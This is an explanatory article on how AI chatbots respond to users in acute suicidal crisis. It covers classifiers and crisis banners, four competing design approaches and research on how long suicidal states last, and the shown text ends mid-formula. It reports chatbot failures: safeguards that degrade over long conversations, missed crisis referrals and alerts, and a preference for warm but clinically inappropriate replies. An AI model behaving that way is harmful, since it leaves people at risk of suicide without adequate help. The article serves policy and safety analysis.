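# How AI chatbots should respond to short-lived suicidal crises

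## Suicidal crises and how chatbots handle them

A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person's wish to die, or their readiness to act on it, rises sharply. Many crises peak and ease within minutes or hours. People in crisis have long turned to friends, doctors and telephone helplines, and some now type to general-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies did not build these chatbots as mental health services, but they are available at any hour and seem private. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear a call will end in an involuntary hospital stay, as Saltz and Leibowicz note in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

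The design problem comes from the timing. A person sends a message when their suicidal intent is at its highest, and the chatbot answers in seconds, before anyone else is likely to know about the exchange. It usually has no record of the person's history and no way to go to them. It can try to delay a suicide attempt, keep the person in contact, refer them to a crisis line (a phone, text or chat service where trained people answer) or help them involve someone else. Which of these should come first and how well any of them works are still disputed.

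Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, or call Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The Find a Helpline directory lists local services elsewhere. Anyone in immediate danger can call the emergency services.

### Thoughts, desire, intent and attempts

Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide. Clinicians distinguish passive ideation, which is wishing to be dead without intending to cause it, from active ideation, which is thinking about killing oneself. Suicidal desire is how much a person wants to kill themselves at a given moment, and suicidal intent is how far they mean to act on that desire at that moment. A person may badly want to die but have no intention of acting, for example because their child is asleep in the next room. A plan is a person's idea of how and when they would act. An attempt is an act of self-injury carried out with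 at least some intent to die. Self-injury without any such intent is called non-suicidal self-injury, and people often use it to relieve intense emotional pain. The same person may do both at different times.

An acute suicidal state is a period when a person's desire or intent to die by suicide is much stronger than usual. It differs from long-standing suicidal thoughts, which some people live with for years at a fairly steady level. An acute state can occur in people who already have such thoughts or in people who rarely had them before. Many people in an acute state are ambivalent, meaning they want to die and want to live at the same time.

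A person in any of these conditions can say "I want to die." Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, so the statement can quickly stop being true. A clinician would ask further questions, often with a structured tool such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, and would ask about past attempts and self-harm, which are the strongest predictors of later suicide. Most chatbots have no access to that history, and even clinicians who have it predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot's reply therefore has to suit a person whose risk is unknown.

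### From the message to the reply

OpenAI and Anthropic have described their systems in some detail. In both systems, a message that discloses suicidal intent starts several processes, and the model that writes the reply runs only one of them.

Training shapes how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for appropriate answers. The company decides what counts as appropriate using people's feedback and data it generates to reflect the character it wants Claude to have, with advice from in-house experts. It also puts guidance on sensitive conversations into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).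 If a user expresses suicidal intent, the trained reply acknowledges the feeling and names a service: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or Find a Helpline in most other places.

A smaller model called a classifier runs alongside the main model and scans the conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it detects them on Claude's consumer app, a banner appears with crisis services for the user's region. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from this detection system, not from Claude, so a user may see a reply from one system beside a notice from another. The classifier also responds to fiction that centers on suicide and to people asking how to help someone else, so a banner doesn't necessarily mean the user is at risk. After a banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. If a user's suicidal intent rises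 again in that time, they depend on what Claude writes or on remembering where the helpline link was.

ChatGPT's classifiers also block replies that violate the model's safety training, although OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that they sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and let through content they should have blocked. The following month, the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

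Warning signs that build up slowly are harder to handle. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. A user can also show distress in one conversation and ask a harmless-looking question in the next. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for such cases, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

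Humans rarely get involved in these cases, and when they do, it is late. In August 2025, OpenAI's reviewers looked at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and the company could refer those cases to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that, as of early 2026, passed self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI has since added an option for adults to choose a contact in advance, whom trained staff may alert after reviewing a flagged conversation. It aims to finish that review in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). That is fast for a company with so many users, but an acute crisis may have peaked by then. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns raised outside its automated detection,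 such as reports from other users, but its published protocol gives little detail about them.

### How many people this involves

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a separate measure that counts messages instead of users, it estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

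ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week, as Platformer calculated. Almost a year later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the same data and put the number at more than a million. By then OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). At the same rate, that would be 1.5 million people or more. But the rate may well have changed, and OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

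Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of the users who express suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the 0.15% figure is right, 150 users in every 100,000 express intent, and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the others, so only about one flag in eight is correct. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. False positives matter for design as well as counting, because messaging a wrongly flagged user's mother does much more harm than the little done by showing the user a banner they can dismiss.

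The weekly figure also does not show how many people were in an acute state. Someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and mentions an old plan may count the same as someone at peak intent. The figure covers one company's product and leaves out anyone who gave no explicit sign.

### What the main developers do

Three more terms help in comparing the companies. In a hard stop, the chatbot gives a crisis line's details and declines to continue the conversation. A warm handoff is a referral in which the first helper stays until the next one has made contact. A safety plan is a short written list that a helper and the person at risk draw up together. It covers warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to put time or distance between the person and anything they might use to harm themselves.

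Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six developers had published as of February 2026. They prepared the comparison for a workshop that the Partnership on AI held in March 2026 at OpenAI's New York offices, and they warned against reading it as a ranking. The comparison mainly covers companies' public documents, which may differ from how their products behave.

| Developer and product | Practice in February 2026, from Saltz and Leibowicz |
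|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier triggers a crisis banner; the company audits the model for agreement with a user's hopeless thoughts |
| DeepSeek (chatbot) | No mention of suicide or self-harm in the terms of use; no public safety framework |
| Google (Gemini) | Filters for dangerous content; a flagged message leads to crisis resources and the conversation does not continue |
| Meta (Llama) | A safety classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, which outside developers may switch on or leave off |
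| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises that direct attention to the user's surroundings, and crisis lines |
| xAI (Grok) | A ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent |

Google's entry was the first to go out of date. In February, its policy amounted to a hard stop. In April 2026, Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson announced in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini would show a "one-touch" panel for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line, and that the option would stay available for the rest of the conversation. They also described replies that encourage people to seek help and avoid validating urges to self-harm. The conversation is now meant to continue after the panel appears.

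Anthropic has added a link to a digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. The user fills it in alone, one step at a time, in about five minutes, whereas a clinician and patient write one together. Anthropic tells users that the plan is best made when they feel steadier and is no substitute for a helpline in a crisis, but it suggests filling one in while waiting for a helpline to answer. Besides its safety summaries and the alerts for adults, OpenAI now automatically moves users into a mode with stronger protections if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

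Chatbots refer people to much the same crisis lines. Claude's banner uses a directory from the company ThroughLine that covers services in more than 170 countries. Pi, a chatbot from the smaller developer Inflection AI, uses the same directory under the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*. Chatbots differ more in whether the model keeps talking after the number appears, how long the link stays on the screen, and whether anyone checks that the person got through.

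None of the published practices amounts to a warm handoff. Google's panel makes a crisis line quicker to reach, but the user still has to contact it. Anthropic sends nothing from a conversation to the helpline. This protects the user's privacy, but a person who has just explained everything to Claude must explain it again to a stranger. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains largely unsolved.

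Chatbots also may not always behave as their companies' published practices describe. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's teen mode after its launch in August 2026 and found that it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. ChatGPT is also supposed to alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but ChatGPT sent no alerts. OpenAI said that links take several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough, but the institute replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that, as NPR reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

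Even a system that worked exactly as its developer intended would not satisfy every clinician. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, other physicians and psychologists to judge whether replies about suicide and other mental health matters were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

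## Four views of what a model should do first

Clinicians, researchers, bereaved families and AI companies disagree about what a chatbot should do first when a user is close to a suicide attempt. Some want it to refer the user to a crisis line at once and say little else. Others want it to keep talking until the worst has passed, to bring in another person, or to act weeks before the crisis. Many people who hold one of these views would also accept parts of another.

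To compare the four views, this section uses an invented user, Dana, who is 34 and lives alone. At 1:10 a.m., she writes to a general-purpose chatbot that she has decided to die. She doesn't say when or how. She has used it for months, mostly for work emails. Over the past three weeks she has also told it that she lost her job, that she isn't sleeping, and that her sister, who lives twenty minutes away, would be better off without her.

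### Refer at once and say little else

If the model's only job is to refer, it tells Dana in two or three sentences that it can't help with this, gives her the 988 number and asks her to call emergency services if she is in immediate danger. If she writes back ten minutes later, she gets the same reply. Unless she reaches a trained person, nobody talks to her for the rest of the hour.

Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland want something close to this. In 2025 they sent 29 chatbot apps a series of increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia scale. None responded adequately as the risk rose, according to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Wojciech Pichowicz, one of the researchers, thinks a chatbot in that position should say, "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately."

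Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit calls on OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm methods, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Read narrowly, that rule would not end Dana's conversation, because she has named no method. New York's legislature requires less. Chatbot makers there must at least detect suicidal expressions and refer users in crisis to services such as hotlines, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). A company can meet that requirement without ending the conversation.

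The case for saying little is that a model has no clinical license or duty of care, and it can't see Dana or go to her. If she has only minutes, typing to the model takes time away from talking to someone who can act. She may also feel helped when she is no safer. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which chatbots graded possible replies to suicidal statements. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when expert suicidologists judged them clinically inappropriate. A model with that bias could comfort Dana for half an hour without making her safer. Saltz and Leibowicz recount that testers at Common Sense Media, worried about teenagers, warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful while it delays human intervention that could save a life.

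Another advantage of a fixed referral is that a company can check it in advance, but the Wroclaw team found that companies often had not. Most of the apps gave American numbers, and only just over half could name the right number after the researchers supplied a location.

Giving Dana a crisis line number helps only if she uses it. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) called a link to 988 or Crisis Text Line the "gold standard" for a safe response, but identified getting people to the right care at the right moment as the real difficulty. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, cite a qualitative study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, in which none reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one. A study of chatbot users may miss people who called the number and never thought of the chatbot as their source of help. Still, Dana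 could have called a crisis line at ten past one but wrote to a chatbot instead.

### Stay until the peak passes

Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now. The psychiatrist Allen Frances interviewed her for Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). Whiteside describes people with overwhelming suicidal urges as "on fire emotionally." Their thoughts spiral, their attention narrows to a single escape, and they struggle to remember having coped before. She says they want relief more than death, and don't realize that they probably won't feel this strongly in a few days or even a few hours.

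Whiteside would have the model first find out how urgent the situation is, because someone who plans to act today needs a different reply from someone whose thoughts come and go. To a person in an acute crisis, the model could say, "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes." In the same message, it would offer to connect them with 988 without waiting for the peak to pass. It would also stay with them and share ways to lower their distress while they are on the line.

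The model would ask Dana whether she might act tonight and propose getting through ten minutes together. It might then use the sequence that Now Matters Now calls "Stop, Drop, and Roll." Dana would stop anything that could raise the danger, such as drinking or planning. She would calm her body, perhaps with paced breathing, and then turn back to another person or a healthy distraction. If she called 988, the model would remain available during and after the call. If she refused, it would propose another ten minutes and offer the call again. If the urge had eased by two o'clock, they could write down what had helped and whom she would contact in the morning.

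Saltz and Leibowicz support staying for a different reason. They argue that a company may itself be causing harm if it could help a user in crisis but has its chatbot end the conversation. One person they consulted suggested that chatbots might act as "gatekeepers." In suicide prevention, gatekeepers are ordinary people, such as teachers or clergy, who have learned to ask about suicide, persuade a person to accept help, and refer them to it. Nobody expects a gatekeeper to provide treatment, which partly answers the objection that a model is not a clinician.

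*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) develops the gatekeeper idea into design principles for adults and older adolescents. The model should ask users directly about their risk and respond in proportion. It should stay supportive before and during a referral, and can help a nervous user practice a crisis-line call. It should also acknowledge that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

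Each side can accuse the other of serving the companies. Kaveladze and colleagues think developers use refusals to limit their liability. But Microsoft Research supported their work, several of them have worked for Microsoft, and they suggest that governments might shield developers from liability if their products follow crisis-support guidelines. Frances blames OpenAI for putting engagement ahead of safety, and a model that stays with someone for an hour also adds an hour of engagement.

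Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, propose a middle course between refusal and open-ended talk, in which the chatbot offers an adolescent a short, structured program outside the chat, with content that researchers can test in advance. They cite a randomized study that compared an enhanced program of this kind with a standard crisis-line response alone. Users who received the program were more than twice as likely to use the resources on offer, and their hopelessness fell further. This is useful evidence against giving only a crisis-line number, but weaker evidence for a long conversation with a model, because the program was a fixed one on a social media platform and the reported results don't include suicide attempts. Schleider and Morris also helped run the study, and Morris heads Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI.

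Staying only works if Dana's intent falls, or at least doesn't rise, while she talks. Text-based crisis services staffed by people give some reason to hope for this. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that these services reduce short-term distress, but that there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts and behavior. A model may do worse than a trained person, particularly because its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Staying also keeps the conversation going when mistakes would be most dangerous.

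### Bring in another person

A third group would judge the model's first reply by whether it helps Dana get someone to be with her. The model would ask who she could bear to have around tonight. If she mentioned her sister, it would offer to help her write a short message, such as "I'm not safe on my own, can you come over?" It would keep talking with her while she sent it and waited. If her sister didn't answer within a few minutes, it would ask about a neighbor or a friend. It would keep the 988 number visible throughout. Ideally, her sister would be with her by two o'clock.

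Unlike a chatbot, a person in the room can physically help. Dana's sister can keep her away from anything she might use to harm herself, notice whether she has been drinking, drive her to a hospital and stay until morning. Whiteside also supports this approach, and says chatbots should push harder towards human connection as distress rises. Some suicidal users set up a chatbot as a personal therapist and instruct it not to refer them to anyone. Whiteside says the chatbot should answer that it is a machine and can't be their therapist, then help them work out whom they might talk to.

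The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, asks companies to make it easier for young people to reach someone who can help. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* proposes cards that let a young person contact a parent, a counselor or 988 with one tap. If home is unsafe, the foundation wants the chatbot to help the young person tell another adult. It also calls for a warm handoff to crisis services and objects to systems that shut young people out.

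ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which alerts someone the user chose in advance, partly follows this approach. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The contact learns only that self-harm came up and receives no transcript. OpenAI quotes Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, who calls social connection "a powerful protective factor." The feature helps Dana only if she enrolled earlier and her sister accepted the invitation. Even then, a message from Dana might reach her sister long before OpenAI's staff finished their review.

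Saltz and Leibowicz explain that strong relationships can protect a person even when they have serious risk factors, such as depression or a recent loss. This claim is about relationships over months and years, so it doesn't mean that a message at one in the morning will protect someone, especially if the relationship is part of the problem. Dana already believes that she burdens her sister, and a tired or frightened reply could seem to confirm it.

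This approach therefore assumes that someone safe exists, will answer and will know what to do, and that Dana will agree to contact them. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as an unsolved problem that some users prefer talking to AI and don't want a handoff. Schleider and Morris write that alerts to teenagers' parents may help if companies calibrate them well and explain them openly, but could otherwise discourage young people from disclosing anything.

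### Act before the last minutes

Some researchers think a model's response should start before the hour after ten past one. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that risk often builds over days or weeks of conversation. A user may sleep less, withdraw from other people and become absorbed in the chatbot even though no single reply looks unsafe. Adam Raine sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months. His family's lawsuit seeks a rule for ending dangerous conversations. For Morrin, Raine's death is also evidence that developers should track how a user changes over a long exchange and offer crisis resources and human support earlier.

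In Dana's case, the model's first useful reply would have come three weeks earlier. When she wrote that she had lost her job and couldn't sleep, it would have asked how she was coping. When she wrote that her sister would be better off without her, it would have asked directly whether she was thinking about suicide. If she said yes but had no intention of acting, it would have offered to help her write a safety plan that afternoon, while she could still think clearly about whom to call and how to make her home safer. In a later conversation, it would have asked whether the plan still suited her. At ten past one, she and the model could then have spent the next hour working through the plan, written in her own words. The Jed Foundation would add a short check-in 24 to 72 hours after the crisis, modeled on the "caring contacts" that some suicide prevention programs send.

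To do this, a chatbot has to carry signs of distress from one conversation to the next, which is called cross-session risk tracking. OpenAI does part of this with its safety summaries. In May 2026, it reported that they had improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 39% in difficult test cases that spanned several conversations. It didn't give the starting rate, so the gain could be from 30% to about 42% or from 65% to about 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they may contain some errors about a very sensitive subject. Their main purpose is to make ChatGPT more cautious, which is different from helping Dana write a plan on a calm afternoon.

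Memory doesn't guarantee good timing either. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, ran 14,256 simulations based on chatbot histories that 22 people had donated. Each ran for 60 sessions, with one language model playing the user and another playing an assistant with memory. In most of the simulations, the researchers inserted a crisis halfway through (suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety) and varied whether the user brought it up again and how the recovery went.

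After a crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than in comparable periods without one. When the advice didn't fit, it mostly came too soon, most often when the user's recovery had stalled. The assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected. It was a mid-sized open model and the users were simulated, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. They suggest that a company would have to train a model specifically to follow up, because remembering a crisis didn't make this one do so.

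Acting earlier works only if people show warning signs in their chats while there is still time. Dana did, but someone whose crisis starts with an argument may show none beforehand. Morrin also cautions that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Users who find frequent interventions intrusive may also stop confiding in the chatbot or stop using it.

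### Whether constant availability changes the problem

The most pessimistic view of intervening in the minutes before a suicide attempt comes from psychiatry. In *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on whether clinicians can prevent suicides, partly because they think families and investigators blame clinicians for deaths that nobody could have foreseen. They note that many people who attempt suicide do so within minutes of deciding to. To intervene in that time, a clinician would have to learn of the decision almost as soon as the person made it and already be in the right place. They call this very challenging and often impossible.

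Clinicians can't get around this problem by working out beforehand who will need them, because most people who later die by suicide haven't yet decided to at the time of any assessment. According to Beezhold and colleagues, even among the psychiatric inpatients whom the best possible system rated at highest risk, only about two in 100 would die by suicide in the following year, a figure close to Robert Litman's estimate. The system would also miss most of the patients who died. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence therefore tells clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment.

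Beezhold and colleagues grant that, as a matter of common sense, help may be most likely to succeed after the person has decided, but object that almost nobody can be there to give it. An always-available chatbot changes this part of the argument, because Dana has told it about her decision and it can answer within seconds. It may also reach people whom mental health services don't. About 75% of people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom are not under the care of those services at the time.

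But a chatbot can be there only for people who write to it between deciding and acting, and nobody knows how many do. Even for them, its presence may not be enough. Beezhold and colleagues quote a British national inquiry which found that 28% of the mental health inpatients who died by suicide were under enhanced observation at the time, with a nurse either checking on them every 15 to 30 minutes or staying with them constantly. The figure shows that people can die with trained staff close by, though not that observation fails, because hospitals reserve it for the patients they are most worried about. A chatbot has far less power to intervene than a nurse.

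The chatbot could also harm Dana by answering badly, whereas a clinician who can't reach her in time leaves her no worse off. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides linked to chatbot use since March 2023, but stressed that a link doesn't establish a cause.

So constant availability answers the objection that nobody can be present, at least for people like Dana. It doesn't answer the objection about prediction, which still applies to any attempt to act earlier. A company that used cross-session tracking to identify the few users who will attempt suicide would probably get the same false alarms as hospitals. It would do better to offer a safety plan to everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, since the offer is a small burden on someone who turns out not to need it. The same reasoning supports replying carefully to Dana whether or not she is one of the few who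 would have died, and being more hesitant to contact her sister without her consent.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy a person in danger should keep. Much of it would narrow if researchers could answer a few factual questions:

- How long does an acute suicidal state last, and how often does it return? Ten minutes of company is worth most to Dana if the urge fades and stays away. If it comes back the next night, she also needs a plan and other people.
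- Do people contact a crisis line after a chatbot gives them the number, and does further conversation make them more or less likely to? If most people call straight away, the model has little reason to say more.
- Does talking to a model during a crisis lower suicidal intent or prolong it? Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or help-seeking.
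- How often does someone in crisis have a safe person who will answer, and what happens after they do?
- Among people who attempt suicide, how many showed signs of it in earlier conversations, and how long before? If few did, cross-session tracking will miss most of them, and the reply at ten past one matters all the more.

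## How long acute suicidal states last

Whether ten more minutes of conversation would help Dana depends partly on how long her suicidal intent stays high. Published figures range from minutes to years, largely because researchers have timed different things. They have used three measures:

- The thought-to-attempt interval starts when the suicidal thoughts that lead to an attempt begin, and ends with the attempt.
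- The decision-to-attempt interval starts when the person decides to attempt suicide, and also ends with the attempt.
- The duration of raised desire or intent is how long either one stays above the person's usual level. Researchers can measure it in people who never attempt suicide.

Both intervals end at the attempt, so neither shows how long the urge would have lasted if the person hadn't acted. Someone who makes an attempt eight minutes after deciding might have felt differently four minutes later or felt the same until morning. Short intervals mean that help has to come quickly, but to learn whether a crisis passes, researchers have to follow people who get through it.

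### From a thought or a decision to an attempt

*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with people who came to a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, after a suicide attempt. Over 18 months in 2004 and 2005, 105 patients were eligible and 82 took part, all within three days of the attempt. The interviewer asked each patient when the suicidal thoughts behind the attempt had begun and, separately, when they had decided to act.

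Of the 82 patients, 39 (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first of those thoughts and the attempt, and 61 (74.4%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt. With so few patients, chance alone could shift either figure by about ten percentage points. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day, so an average would describe few of the patients.

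Patients who had thought about suicide for more than ten minutes before the attempt had been more determined to die. They averaged 17.2 on the Beck Suicide Intent Scale, which runs from 0 to 30, while the others averaged 13.1. One item on the scale measures how long the person had considered the attempt, so the duration and intent measures overlap slightly, but that item is worth only two points. Deisenhammer's team suggested that people who dwell on suicide for longer may be at higher risk of dying by it.

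The team found no link between speed and impulsivity as a personality trait. The faster and slower groups had similar scores on the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about how a person usually acts and plans. They were also similar in age, sex and history of attempts. Impulsivity may still be related to suicide risk. In research covered by the 2025 review *Suicide and its relationship to aggression and impulsivity*, people in a recent suicidal crisis scored higher on the same scale than people with past attempts. One theory is that people who attempt suicide tend to prefer immediate escape to later rewards, but *When to quit* (Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. These findings would not allow a chatbot to infer from months of Dana's careful work emails that she will take her time tonight.

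In *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) studied a more severe group, 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston, Texas, who had survived nearly lethal attempts. They asked only how long passed between the decision to attempt suicide and the attempt. Of these patients, 24% said less than five minutes, including seven who said one second. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to a summary on the Harvard School of Public Health's *When?* page. The remaining 29% said more than an hour.

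The Houston patients who acted within five minutes were less likely to have expected to die, but their injuries were about as severe as the other patients'. Half of the patients without depression had acted that fast, compared with a fifth of those with it, although only 20 patients did not have depression. A chatbot that looks for weeks of low mood might therefore miss some of the people who act fastest. About a third of the patients who acted within five minutes, and about a third of the others, had told someone they were considering suicide or had left clues.

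In other hospital samples, many patients also attempted suicide soon after deciding to. *Socio-demographic characteristics, clinical profile and prevalence of existing mental illness* found that 31% of patients at two hospitals in Hawassa, Ethiopia, had acted within five minutes of deciding. *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients* (Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020) found the same for about 40% of 57 people who had recently attempted suicide. ScienceAlert reported that most patients in that study had taken either less than five minutes or more than three hours.

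Cáceda and his team also tested how people judged time, with tasks such as producing an interval of 35 seconds. Participants who stopped early had felt more time pass than actually had. The more severe a person's suicidal thoughts were, the slower time seemed to pass, regardless of their level of depression. Cáceda told PsyPost that this probably makes the distress of a crisis worse (Dolan, 2021, *Perception of time slowing may influence the suicidal process*). If time also seems slower during the crisis itself, what a person remembers as ten minutes may have been less, and a ten-minute wait suggested by a chatbot may feel longer than that to Dana. But the participants did these tasks outside the crisis, and mostly over much shorter periods.

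Cáceda also said in that interview that about half of the people who attempt suicide do so within ten minutes of deciding. That is close to the Innsbruck figure for the time between the first thought and the attempt, but well below the 74% who reported ten minutes or less between the decision and the attempt. "Half within ten minutes" is therefore ambiguous unless the interval is stated.

The largest study, *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015), used days instead of minutes. It analyzed 2,274 patients who had come to emergency departments in Iwate, Japan, over 12 years. Suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt in 59.7% of cases, two to seven days before in 21.6%, and more than a week before in 18.6%. Death was most common when the thoughts had lasted more than a week (3.3%, compared with 1.2% for the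 shorter periods). But the same-day group was so much larger that it had 16 deaths, compared with 14 in the group whose thoughts had lasted more than a week.

### Measuring desire and intent as they change

Real-time monitoring can time a crisis that ends without a suicide attempt, which interviews after an attempt can't do. Participants use their phones to report repeatedly how they feel. Daniel Coppersmith, who led one such study, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) that the field still had no answer to basic questions such as how long suicidal thoughts last.

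*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. For 42 days, an app sent them five surveys a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On four days a week, it followed up to two of these with a burst of six more, ten minutes apart. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strong their desire and intent to kill themselves were "right now." They completed 20,255 surveys, slightly more than half of them in bursts.

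Most participants usually answered zero to both questions. Some stayed at their usual level except for occasional episodes of higher ratings. In this group, the median episode lasted 1.96 hours for desire and 1.09 hours for intent. The middle half of the desire episodes lasted between about 20 minutes and three hours. These episodes included small rises, so many were probably much milder than Dana's state.

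Coppersmith's team estimated how long the severe states lasted using a Markov model, which sorts the ratings into levels (zero, low, moderate and severe) and estimates how likely a person is to move from one level to another in a given time. With all the surveys included, severe desire lasted 2.83 hours on average and severe intent 2.92 hours. From these results and the episode counts, the team concluded that raised suicidal thinking lasts about one to three hours on average.

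The participants were not typical of everyone who might tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. According to the preprint by Coppersmith and colleagues, half had had such thoughts on at least 1,825 days, the equivalent of five years, and about two-thirds had attempted suicide before. On average, they answered only 39% of the surveys they could have answered, and people may be especially likely to ignore their phones when they feel worst. The app also sent its regular surveys only during each person's waking hours, and the preprint's episode counts exclude episodes that ran overnight. The estimates are therefore weakest for someone like Dana, who is awake and in crisis at 1:10 a.m.

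### Why closer surveys gave shorter estimates

The Markov model's estimates depended heavily on the time between surveys. The estimated average duration of severe desire was 9.5 hours using only surveys that were hours apart, but 1.4 hours using only those that were close together. For severe intent, the estimates were 9.4 and 1.2 hours.

Widely spaced surveys can make severe states seem longer than they are. If a participant rated their suicidal desire as 9 at noon, 3 at one o'clock and 9 again at four, surveys at noon and four would miss the drop, and the person would seem to have spent the whole afternoon in a severe state. Surveys every ten minutes would show that the first severe state ended within the hour. Widely spaced surveys also miss many short states, so the states they do catch tend to be long. In the study, six people reported high intent during a burst but never in a regular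 survey.

The longer estimate may still be partly right. In theory, the model corrects for the time between surveys, so both datasets should have produced similar estimates. The nearly sevenfold gap suggests that the model is too simple. Suicidal desire may fall and rise again many times within a bad day. The model also counts a severe state as over when a rating drops from 8 to 7, which few clinicians would call the end of a crisis. A burst covers only about an hour, so it can't track a long state from beginning to end. The 1.4-hour estimate may best describe the time until a person first gets some relief, and the whole bad spell may last much longer.

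Coppersmith and his team acknowledge that their models probably don't fit suicidal thinking exactly, and their finding needs to be replicated in other groups. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India*, a 2025 paper based on less frequent phone surveys, still listed bursts of frequent surveys as a next step for measuring how long suicidal thoughts last.

### Intent usually falls faster than desire

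The researchers used a second model to study how desire and intent affect each other. It treats each as something that events push away from a person's usual level and that then drifts back. In simplified form:

change in desire per hour = −a × desire + outside events

change in intent per hour = −b × intent + c × desire + outside events

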